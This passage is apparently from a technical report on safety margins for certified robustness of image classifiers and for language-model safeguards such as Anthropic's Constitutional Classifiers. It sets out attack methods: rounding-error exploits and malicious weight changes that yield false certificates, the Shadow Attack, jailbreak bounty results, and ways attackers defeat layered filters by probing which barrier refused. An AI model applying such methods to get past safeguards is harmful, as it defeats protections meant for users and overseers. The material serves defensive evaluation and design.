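Even without bugs, the power method can overstate the radius. The spectral norm of a matrix $M$ is the most it can stretch any vector, and the power method estimates it from the stretch of one vector, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. For example, a layer that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone has a spectral norm of 2. Starting from $v = (1, 1)$, the power method gives 1.581, then 1.955, then 1.997. A program that stopped at 1.955 would be 2.2% too low for this layer. Over ten such layers, the product would be 20% too low and the radius 25% too large, so if the program reported a radius of 72/255, the proven radius would be only about 57/255.

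*Gram iteration* approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces $M$ with $M^\top M$, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and undoes the squaring with further square roots:

$$\|M\| \;\le\; \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}, \qquad M_0 = M, \quad M_{k+1} = M_k^\top M_k.$$

For the same layer it gives 2.236, then 2.031, then 2.001. If the program stops early, the radius is too small, which is safe.

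Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration in a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check code against a mathematical specification. On a digit network trained for robustness, their certifier approved 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo program, so ensuring soundness barely lowered the result. But the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and these do poorly on photographs. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.0% at a radius of 36/255. It cannot handle the most accurate Lipschitz-bounded networks, such as the largest LipNeXt, which reaches 81.7% at the same radius.

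### Does the proof allow for rounding?

Most proofs treat a network's scores as exact, but a computer rounds after every operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used the resulting error to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier.

1. Take an image that the verifier has proved robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
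2. Use the verifier to find the permitted perturbation that comes closest to changing the answer.
3. Make random changes of up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to patches of that perturbed image until rounding errors tip the answer.

In one experiment, researchers searched for adversarial images inside regions that a verifier had declared safe. They used 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five standard ways of running the same network, and found an adversarial image in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast method for graphics processors, which makes larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82. A proof that holds for a network on one software library can therefore fail for the same network on another.

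CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified none of the darkened digits because its bounds leave some slack. That slack does not protect against an attacker who also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which rounding errors determined the answer, and CROWN wrongly certified it. They also reject the simple remedy of verifying a budget of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999, since the error is not guaranteed to be that small.

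Murray tested whether Tobler and colleagues' certifier has the same weakness. The certifier's own calculations are exact, but it treats the network's as exact too. On honestly trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ or less, and a search of the test images at the usual radii found none. Murray then changed the digit network as a malicious supplier might, by adding a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two steps cancel in exact arithmetic, but in the usual 32-bit format neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors become large compared with the true scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images. Murray found adversarial images for 24 of them at the usual radius of 0.3. The same change to a CIFAR-10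 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued, and the search may have missed others.

To prevent false certificates, Murray subtracts a proven limit on the rounding error from the score margin. The new certifier rejected every known false certificate. It lowered certified accuracy from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST and from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10, though using measurements from a higher-precision run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%. It certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which matters because large networks often use low precision to save time. Brau and colleagues point out that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline, including training.

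An assessor should find out which number format and software the network will use, and who supplied the weights. A safety factor of 2 is far more than enough to cover rounding error in an honestly trained network using 32-bit arithmetic, but no fixed factor is enough if the weights come from an untrusted source.

### Is the certified answer right?

A certified answer can be stable but wrong, and Murray's results for exact arithmetic show how often this happens. HIGGS is a particle physics task with two classes. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

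| Task | Clean accuracy | Answers certified | Certified and correct | Errors among certified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.1% | 83.7% | 79.5% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 46.1% | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| HIGGS | 71.9% | 82.9% | 62.7% | 24.4% |

On HIGGS, the network gets 28.1% of all answers wrong, and a certified answer is only slightly more reliable than one taken without any check. A supplier who quotes the share of answers certified could report 82.9% for this network. Only 62.7% of answers are both certified and correct, and the assessor should insist on that figure.

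### Does the certified region match the threat?

A region can be so large that the right answer changes inside it. Tramèr and colleagues showed this for images of digits at a max-norm budget of 0.4. It also happens at the more common budget of 0.3, where people gave a new label to 21% of the images altered by a program and 26% of those altered by hand.

A region can also be too small for what attackers do. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, created images that a certified classifier both mislabels and certifies. Their *Shadow Attack* picks a wrong class $\bar{y}$ and looks for the perturbation that maximises

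$$-L(x+\delta,\, \bar{y}) \;-\; \lambda_c\, C(\delta) \;-\; \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) \;-\; \lambda_s\, D(\delta).$$

The first term rewards a confident wrong answer. Against a smoothed classifier, it is averaged over hundreds of noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier assigns nearly all of them to the wrong class. The other terms penalise large average changes in colour ($C$), abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels ($TV$) and differences between the red, green and blue changes ($D$). The resulting perturbation has a large $\ell_2$ norm but looks like a faint shadow and is hard to notice.

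On CIFAR-10 with smoothing noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, the attacked images had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the clean ones. The attacked images also had the larger mean at the other three noise levels. On ImageNet, where the attack tried only 10 of the 999 wrong classes, the two means were about equal at $\sigma = 0.25$, and the attacked images had the smaller mean at 0.5 and 1.0. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with interval bounds for a max-norm budget of 8/255. On average, about 33% of the attacked images received a certified wrong label, while about 28% of clean images received a certified correct label.

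The certificates were all mathematically correct, because the perturbations were larger than the certified distance and the altered images were surrounded by images with the same wrong label. The attack makes a certificate unreliable as a sign that an input is genuine. A detector that rejects inputs with a small certified radius, like the one Zhang and colleagues proposed, catches attacks within the perturbation budget but would accept many of these altered images.

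The size of the region matters as much as its shape. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a test of a classifier on images slanted sideways. The verifier certified 76 of 100 images when the variable that controls the slant could change by 0.1, but only 4 when it could change by 0.2. Some of the other 96 may have been robust, because the verifier had only 20 minutes per image. A designer who expects changes of up to 0.1 and wants a safety factor of 2 needs the result for 0.2, which certifies only 4% of the images.

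### Does a test-set figure hold in use?

A certificate for a single input remains valid when the data change, because the proof concerns the network and that input. But the share of inputs that receive a certificate can change a lot. For example, if a classifier has a certified accuracy of 80% on one class and 40% on another, its overall certified accuracy is 60% on a test set with equal numbers of both. If three quarters of the inputs in use come from the weaker class, it is 50%. Fog or a dirty lens can also lower certified accuracy by reducing score margins.

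An operator can track the share of answers that have a certificate without needing labels. A drop in that share is a useful warning, but a steady share doesn't prove that the system is working well, since most of the HIGGS network's wrong answers had certificates.

Guarantees calibrated on a sample are more fragile, since a change in the data can break the guarantee itself. Two results from neighbouring fields suggest how large the effect can be. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a method that returns a set of labels meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate. After calibration on clean ImageNet images, the sets contained the right label 87% of the time under the mildest Gaussian noise and 50% under the strongest. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when their confidence is high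 enough. When 30% of requests fell outside the topics the system covered, precision under an outdated threshold fell to 75.3%. Correcting for the new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Zargarbashi and colleagues' proxy certificates depend on a calibrated threshold in the same way.

Choosing the best of several trained networks can inflate a test-set figure even when the data stay the same. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training. Their certified robustness varied by more than the improvements that much of the literature reports. On MNIST, networks that did well on one test set tended to do well on a second, but the link was weak for a task of spotting frost on Mars. If a developer trained ten networks and reported the best,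 the assessor should ask for its score on images that weren't used to choose it.

### How the four approaches compare

Lipschitz bounds and smoothing each make a network more robust and prove its robustness, as Brau and colleagues note. Adversarial training does only the first, and formal verification does only the second. The accuracies in the table are for CIFAR-10.

| Approach | Guarantee | Computation per answer | Model size reached | Accuracy |
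|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | one run | over 300 million weights | 73.7% under attack at max norm 8/255 (Bartoldson and colleagues); 86.1% under attack at $\ell_2$ 0.5 (Wu and colleagues) |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | proof for each input | one run | 2 billion weights | 68.6% certified at $\ell_2$ 0.28; 55.8% at $\ell_2$ 0.42 (Hu and colleagues) |
| Randomized smoothing | proof for each input, with a small chance of error | usually thousands of runs | 8 billion weights, with 200 runs | 65.5% certified at $\ell_2$ 0.5 (Carlini and colleagues) |
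| Formal verification | proof for each region | up to 1,000 seconds in the tests cited here | 138 million weights, on a few easy cases | 66.0% certified at max norm 2/255; 35.5% at 8/255 (Ladner and colleagues) |

Most of these accuracies cannot be ranked. The 73.7% and the 35.5% are for the same perturbation budget, but the first is an upper limit on one network's robust accuracy and the second is a lower limit on another's. The 68.6% and the 66.0% are for perturbation regions that only partly overlap, because one region is defined in $\ell_2$ and the other in the max norm.

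An image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.42, so smoothing and Lipschitz bounds can be compared in one direction. By this comparison, smoothing certifies more images at 0.42 than LipNeXt does, but it requires thousands of runs per image and uses a classifier pretrained on a larger image collection.

Murray tested a Lipschitz certifier and a linear-bound verifier on the same CIFAR-10 network. In exact arithmetic, the verifier's certified accuracy was 41.3% and the Lipschitz certifier's was 36.0%, but the verifier had an easier task because it only had to cover a max-norm region inside the $\ell_2$ region that the Lipschitz certifier covered. When both allowed for 32-bit rounding, the verifier's certified accuracy fell to 3.0% and the Lipschitz certifier's to 27.5%. With that allowance, the verifier took 172 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, and the Lipschitz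 certifier took 14 milliseconds on a laptop.

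## Setting margins for language-model safeguards

The certificates described so far measure a margin as the distance between an input and an altered copy of it. Someone attacking a language model usually has no original input to stay close to and can type anything at any length. Developers of language-model safeguards therefore mostly express the margin as how readily a screening classifier blocks requests, or as how much effort an attacker needs to get past the classifier.

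A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text that an attacker plants in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, to get the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

### Why distance works poorly for text

Text changes in whole characters or in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Deleting the token "not" from an instruction reverses it, but a complete rewrite can keep the meaning. A filter should treat "How do I reset my router?" and "What are the steps for restoring my internet box to factory settings?" alike, though they have few words in common. An edit limit small enough to preserve meaning excludes most rewordings, and one large enough to allow them also allows sentences about something else.

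Attackers also have little reason to keep their changes small. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) notes that the strings automated attacks add to a prompt are easy for people to spot and can be longer than the request.

### Moving a threshold

A screening classifier scores each conversation on how likely it is to be harmful, and the system refuses when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold widens the margin because the classifier catches better-disguised attacks, but the system also refuses more people who meant no harm. This table uses invented rates for a service with a million conversations a day, 100 of which are attacks.

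| Threshold (invented example) | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations refused | Missed per day | Wrongly refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.05% | 40 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.4% | 15 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 4% | 5 | 40,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 25 more attacks a day and wrongly refuses 3,500 more people, or 140 for each additional attack stopped. Lowering it further to 0.1 stops only 10 more attacks a day, with 3,600 wrong refusals for each. That rate could be acceptable for a safeguard against biological weapons but far too high for one against rude poems.

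The missed-attack rate also determines how many attempts an attacker is likely to need. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 64% chance of success within two attempts at a threshold of 0.9, and would need 20 attempts for the same chance at 0.1. In this example, the stricter threshold means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, but it also produces eighty times as many wrong refusals. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so they would probably need fewer attempts.

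Suppose every working attack found in testing scores at least 0.5, and the designer sets the threshold at 0.3 to leave room for better ones. The difference of 0.2 is a safety margin in the engineering sense, but nobody knows how much more skill an attacker needs to lower a score by 0.2. The margin also depends on how good the test attacks were. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that got past 12 published defences and succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found near-zero attack success. The same had happened with image defences.

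Test sets can make strict settings look better than they are. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) reports results for three guardrail levels. The middle one caught 60% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones, and 90% of its flags were correct. At those rates, 90% of flags can be correct only if about half of the test requests were harmful. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, as in the invented example, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

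### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly documented safeguard of this kind comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but not helping someone acquire restricted ones. The researchers turn this list into training data in three steps.

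1. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category on the list.
2. Software varies these by translating and paraphrasing them and by applying known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model generates further attacks, and the researchers add large pools of ordinary harmless text.

They then fine-tune two language models on the result as classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful and updates its score after each token, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

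Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by first limiting wrong refusals. On one collection of multi-turn conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate, and two other collections had limits of 5%. Within those limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks. A bridge engineer does the reverse, first working out the strength needed to carry the load and then accepting the cost of the steel.

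Participants in the main test could earn up to $15,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Each tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives, though nine contained answers to more than six. One report seemed to show complete success because a deployment error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

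However, the classifiers in this test would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The same paper reports a usable refusal rate for a later version that covered only chemical weapons. That version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests with jailbreaks held out from training, it cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%, but no human attackers targeted it. The paper therefore shows strong resistance to human attackers only at an unusable refusal rate.

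Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a long scientific process. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The independence assumption is weak, because a universal jailbreak that works at one step will probably work at the others.

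### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) found that the output classifier missed some harmful answers because it evaluated them without the question. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This increased computation by half, so they put a smaller classifier in front and sent only the conversations it flagged to the larger one. The smaller classifier's threshold can be very strict, because a false alarm there uses some extra computation but doesn't turn a user away.

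In the final system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already computes. For an example model with 27 billion weights, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system combines both stages' scores for those conversations. The combination works better than either stage alone, partly because the two stages' mistakes are less similar than those of two separate classifiers.

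In the table, a vulnerability is an attack that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
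| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and hard to dispute. The ranking by robustness is less certain, because one discovery in 198,000 queries gives a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 0.028 per thousand, above the 0.019 measured for the 2025 design. The tests also used different guarded models, questions and bounties.

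In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. The two-stage system without the probe had passed the same test, but experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The 2025 design also did worse in this round. At a refusal rate of 0.073%, attackers found four universal jailbreaks, which took 27 hours each on average. Hours without a success therefore show only how particular attackers did against particular thresholds, and they set no lower limit on the effort that somebody else would need.

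Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had worked on the 2025 design. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Because the two results differ so much, attackers may be able to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

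### What system cards said in 2026

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the company chose a "wider safety margin" for its cybersecurity classifiers because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests. The classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. At publication, Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

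A false alarm does less harm if the user still gets an answer. When Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers flag a request, the older Opus 4.8 handles it, according to Anthropic's June system card. At least 95% of early sessions never triggered this fallback, according to launch figures in Puresource News. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that roughly 5% of a user's natural queries trigger it and finds the safeguards overeager. He still defends the choice because he thinks the realistic alternative was having only Opus all the time.

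Developers also vary the margin by user. Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers, is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a model trained to refuse more when the system has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. This makes sense in the invented example. If one conversation in 100 from flagged accounts is an attack, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 wrongly refuses about 36 people for each attack stopped, instead of 3,600.

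A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that it handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The other safeguards still have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

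Resistance to prompt injection has both fallen and risen in recent models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that the June model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of such attacks. Systems designed to limit what injected text can do are less affected by these changes.

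### Larger models and longer reasoning

Size alone doesn't reliably make a language model robust. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on classifiers built on two families of models, with up to 14 billion weights. On film reviews, a strong attack succeeded almost every time against one family's smallest model and less than 20% of the time against its largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights did worse than one with 124 million.

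Adversarial training helped at every size, and larger models needed fewer examples to learn from it. But when attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained. If, for example, each doubling of defence computation forces the attacker to use 1.6 times as much for the same success rate, an attacker who also doubles their computation will succeed more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defence might eventually win if the trend continues well past the sizes they tested.

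*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness as the amount of computation an attacker must use. In tests of three Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the larger models took more computation to attack, but their resistance to jailbreaks did not increase by as much. Part of the increase in computation may be because each attempt on a larger model requires more of it.

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has made it more resistant to attack, at least where the rules are clear. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning often drove the attack success rate towards zero in arithmetic tasks where an attacker tried to force a wrong answer and in a browsing task with planted instructions, even though nobody had trained the models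 against these attacks.

More reasoning did not reliably help against requests for harmful advice, however. The attacker often found a wording for which an answer didn't clearly break the policy. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, since more time helps a judge apply the law correctly but cannot fix loopholes in the law. If extra reasoning fails, a developer may need to rewrite the policy before buying more computation.

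The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on whether the attacker can see it. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the attacker could read the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* showed that extra reasoning is also a poor substitute for safety training.

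### Erase-and-check

A proof is possible for text if the attacker can only add tokens to a harmful request. Kumar and colleagues' method, *erase-and-check*, needs a maximum number $d$ of tokens to erase and a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, the method works as follows.

1. Give the whole prompt to the filter.
2. Erase the last token and give the filter what remains.
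3. Repeat until $d$ tokens are gone.
4. Refuse the prompt if the filter flagged any of the versions.

If the harmful request is A B C D E and the attacker adds x y, then with $d = 3$ the third version the filter sees is the original request, A B C D E. If the filter recognises that request on its own, the system refuses the altered prompt too, whatever x and y are. The share of plain harmful requests that the filter catches is therefore a certified lower limit on its detection rate under attack, and it can be measured without running any attacks. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92%. DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned classifier, caught all 120 test requests, which is consistent with a true rate as low as about 97.5%.

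The number of versions of a prompt to check depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If the attacker can add up to $d$ tokens at the end, it is $d + 1$. For a 50-token prompt, checking for one block of up to 30 tokens anywhere requires 1,066 versions, and checking for up to six tokens scattered freely requires over 18 million. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, checking for blocks of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

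Each additional version the filter checks also gives it another chance to flag a harmless prompt. When checking for text added at the end of a prompt, both filters still accepted at least 97% of safe prompts. When checking for blocks inserted anywhere, Llama 2 accepted noticeably fewer safe prompts, and the researchers stopped at 12 tokens. DistilBERT still accepted 98.3% at 30 tokens, probably because its training data included fragments of safe prompts.

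Thirty tokens is a large allowance compared with the radii certified for images. But the guarantee doesn't cover rewording. If the attacker replaces a word of the original request, none of the erased versions equals that request, so the proof no longer applies.

### Certificates that cover replacements

Randomized smoothing can account for replaced text by classifying many copies of the input with random parts deleted and counting the votes, as *CERT-ED* (2024) does. If each token is deleted independently with probability 0.9, all $r$ replaced tokens are deleted with probability $0.9^r$, and the classifier then receives the same input as it would have without the attack. The replacements can therefore shift a class's share of the vote by at most $1 - 0.9^r$, so a class with 95% of the votes keeps its majority after five replacements. However, the classifier receives only a tenth of the text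 on average.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use random deletion to protect Llama 3 against a bounded number of changes. They train the model to handle the deletions and report that the success of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. An earlier certificate, SmoothLLM, assumed that every attack fails once a certain number of characters change. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice because attack success declines gradually as more characters change. A guarantee that relies on an assumption about the attack doesn't cover attacks that violate it.

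Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid random votes by extending Lipschitz bounds to text. The *Levenshtein* or *edit* distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Cat" and "chart" are two edits apart. If one edit can change the lead of class $y$ over class $j$ by at most $G_{yj}$, the answer is safe for

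$$k(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \left\lfloor \frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{G_{yj}} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. A lead of 2.7 with $G = 1$ certifies two edits. As with images, $G$ is a product of one bound per layer, and training has to keep it small. An ordinary text classifier with 89% accuracy had a bound of about 2,850 and no certified answers. Dividing each layer's output by its own bound during training keeps $G$ at 1 or below.

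The table takes one version of the classifier for each task. The Fake-News row rests on only 50 texts per run.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Correct under attack, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| SST-2 (short review sentences) | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 31.4% | 5.9% | 59.8% |
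| Fake-News | 98.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

Except on Fake-News, the certificates almost disappear at two edits, which is about one typo swapping two letters. Clean accuracy also drops substantially. For comparison, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores about 56% on SST-2.

Because text is discrete, one can also check every possible single edit. A news item has up to 85,686 one-edit variants, and checking them took 29 seconds and gave an exact robust accuracy of 62.1%. The Lipschitz bound certified only 38.8%, but took a hundredth of a second. Two edits produce billions of variants, and the exhaustive check ran out of time.

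These results are for small convolutional networks that take individual characters as input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the method does not yet extend to transformers, because attention has no Lipschitz constant and because changing one character can alter how the tokenizer splits the text.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) proposes verifying the threshold itself. Its method defines a region that represents one kind of harmful behaviour and calculates whether a guardrail classifier scores the entire region above its threshold. If it does not, the region contains a gap. This is closer to what a designer wants than a count of edits, because rewordings of the same request could all fall inside one region. The proof would not cover rewordings that fall outside the region.

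## Adding independent barriers around the model

Screening classifiers let some attacks through at any usable threshold, and none of the defences described so far stops every attack. Safety engineers allow for imperfect protections by using several in a row. Hansson lists multiple independent barriers as one of four widely used principles of safe design, along with safety factors, automatic shutdown and the removal of hazards.

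### Hansson's barriers and the Titanic

Each barrier should still work after the one before it has failed. In the Swedish nuclear waste plan that Hansson describes, the waste is held in a copper canister, surrounded by a layer of clay and then by deep rock. The full series is unnecessary according to the usual probability calculations, but the extra layers are there in case the canister fails for a reason not included in those calculations.

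The Titanic had sixteen watertight compartments, and four of them could flood without danger. People believed the ship was unsinkable, so it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and some 1,500 died when it sank in 1912. Hansson argues that a better early barrier does not justify a weaker later one. Hansson would install lifeboats on a new ship even if a risk analysis put their cost at over a billion dollars per life saved, because the analysis may be wrong. Similarly, a proof that certifies a neural network does not justify leaving out the next barrier, because rounding errors and programming faults have produced false certificates.

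Each of the Titanic's compartments was a separate barrier against a single leak, but one iceberg opened more than four of them. An attacker tries to cause this kind of shared failure on purpose.

### What independence is worth

Suppose barriers A and B each miss 1% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses, given that A has missed}).$$

Two barriers, A and B, might each miss 1% of attacks when tested alone. If their failures are independent, B also misses 1% of the attacks that get past A, so the pair misses 0.01% of all attacks. If B misses 20% of the attacks that get past A, the pair misses 0.2%, twenty times as many. If the same inputs defeat both, the pair misses 1% and B adds nothing. Testing each barrier alone gives 1% in all three cases, so a tester has to measure B on the attacks that A missed.

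If barriers fail independently, adding more of them quickly lowers the chance that all fail at once. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, while safety standards call for failure rates below $10^{-9}$ from critical subsystems. Seven independent barriers that each fail 5% of the time would all fail together at a rate of about $8 \times 10^{-10}$. But if one input in a thousand defeats all seven for a shared reason, the joint failure rate is at least $10^{-3}$, and adding more barriers with the same weakness cannot bring it below that.

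Attackers can also search for inputs that get through. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% a failing grade in application security, because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%. If two independent barriers each stop 99% of random attempts, one in 10,000 gets past both. But if refusals reveal which barrier stopped an attempt, and the attacker can separately vary the features each barrier reacts to, the attacker needs only about 100 attempts per barrier, or 200 in total. Refusals should therefore look the same whichever barrier produced them.

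### Transferability and ensembles

Adversarial inputs made for one model often work on another, which researchers call *transferability*. Models trained on similar data for the same task tend to rely on similar features, so they share weaknesses. How much they share varies a lot. Biggio and colleagues' attacks on a substitute malware detector worked almost as well on the real one, whereas the program that beat KataGo seldom beat other Go programs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research that found low transferability between diverse vision-language models.

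Low transferability is weaker protection than it sounds, as two linear classifiers show. Let both have weight vectors of length 1 and the same robust radius $r$ on some image, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An attack aimed only at one classifier also fools the other if its length is at least $r/c$. An attacker who knows both can instead push along the sum of the two vectors, and then needs a length of only

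$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}.$$

| Cosine $c$ | Length needed when the attack targets one classifier and transfers | Length needed when the attack targets both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same weights) | $1.00\,r$ | $1.00\,r$ |
| 0.8 | $1.25\,r$ | $1.05\,r$ |
| 0.5 | $2.00\,r$ | $1.15\,r$ |
| 0.1 | $10.0\,r$ | $1.35\,r$ |
| 0 (unrelated weights) | never transfers | $1.41\,r$ |

In the last row, no attack on one classifier transfers to the other, yet requiring them to agree widens the margin by only 41%. With $n$ unrelated classifiers, the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If each classifier has a radius of 36/255, a designer would need four unrelated classifiers, all in agreement, to reach the required radius of 72/255. With a majority vote, the attacker has fewer classifiers to fool. These figures are only a guide, because real networks have curved boundaries.

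Some designers train the members of an ensemble to fail differently, for instance by rewarding them for disagreeing about which wrong answers are likely. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including an ensemble of this kind. Differences between barriers can still help, as they did in Anthropic's two-stage safeguard.

### Refusing to answer

A system can abstain on doubtful inputs and pass them to a person or a slower method. This assumes that dangerous inputs look doubtful, which an attacker will try to prevent. Ghiasi and colleagues' altered images often had larger certified radii than the clean ones. The assumption can also fail without an attacker. According to the National Academies, a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so a new kind of object that differs in some other respect may not register as new.

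Even a good detector rejects some genuine inputs (in the worst case half of them, for Katz and colleagues' monitor), so abstaining must itself be safe. If a car stops whenever it sees a sign it cannot read, anyone can stop it by printing an unreadable sign. The National Academies prefer graded responses to uncertainty. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead could slow down, turn up its headlights and approach, keeping well clear of the object if it looks able to move.

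### A second sensor of another kind

A sticker that makes a camera misread a sign does not change the distance a lidar measures, which is one reason to use both sensors. This barrier works only if the attacker cannot influence both.

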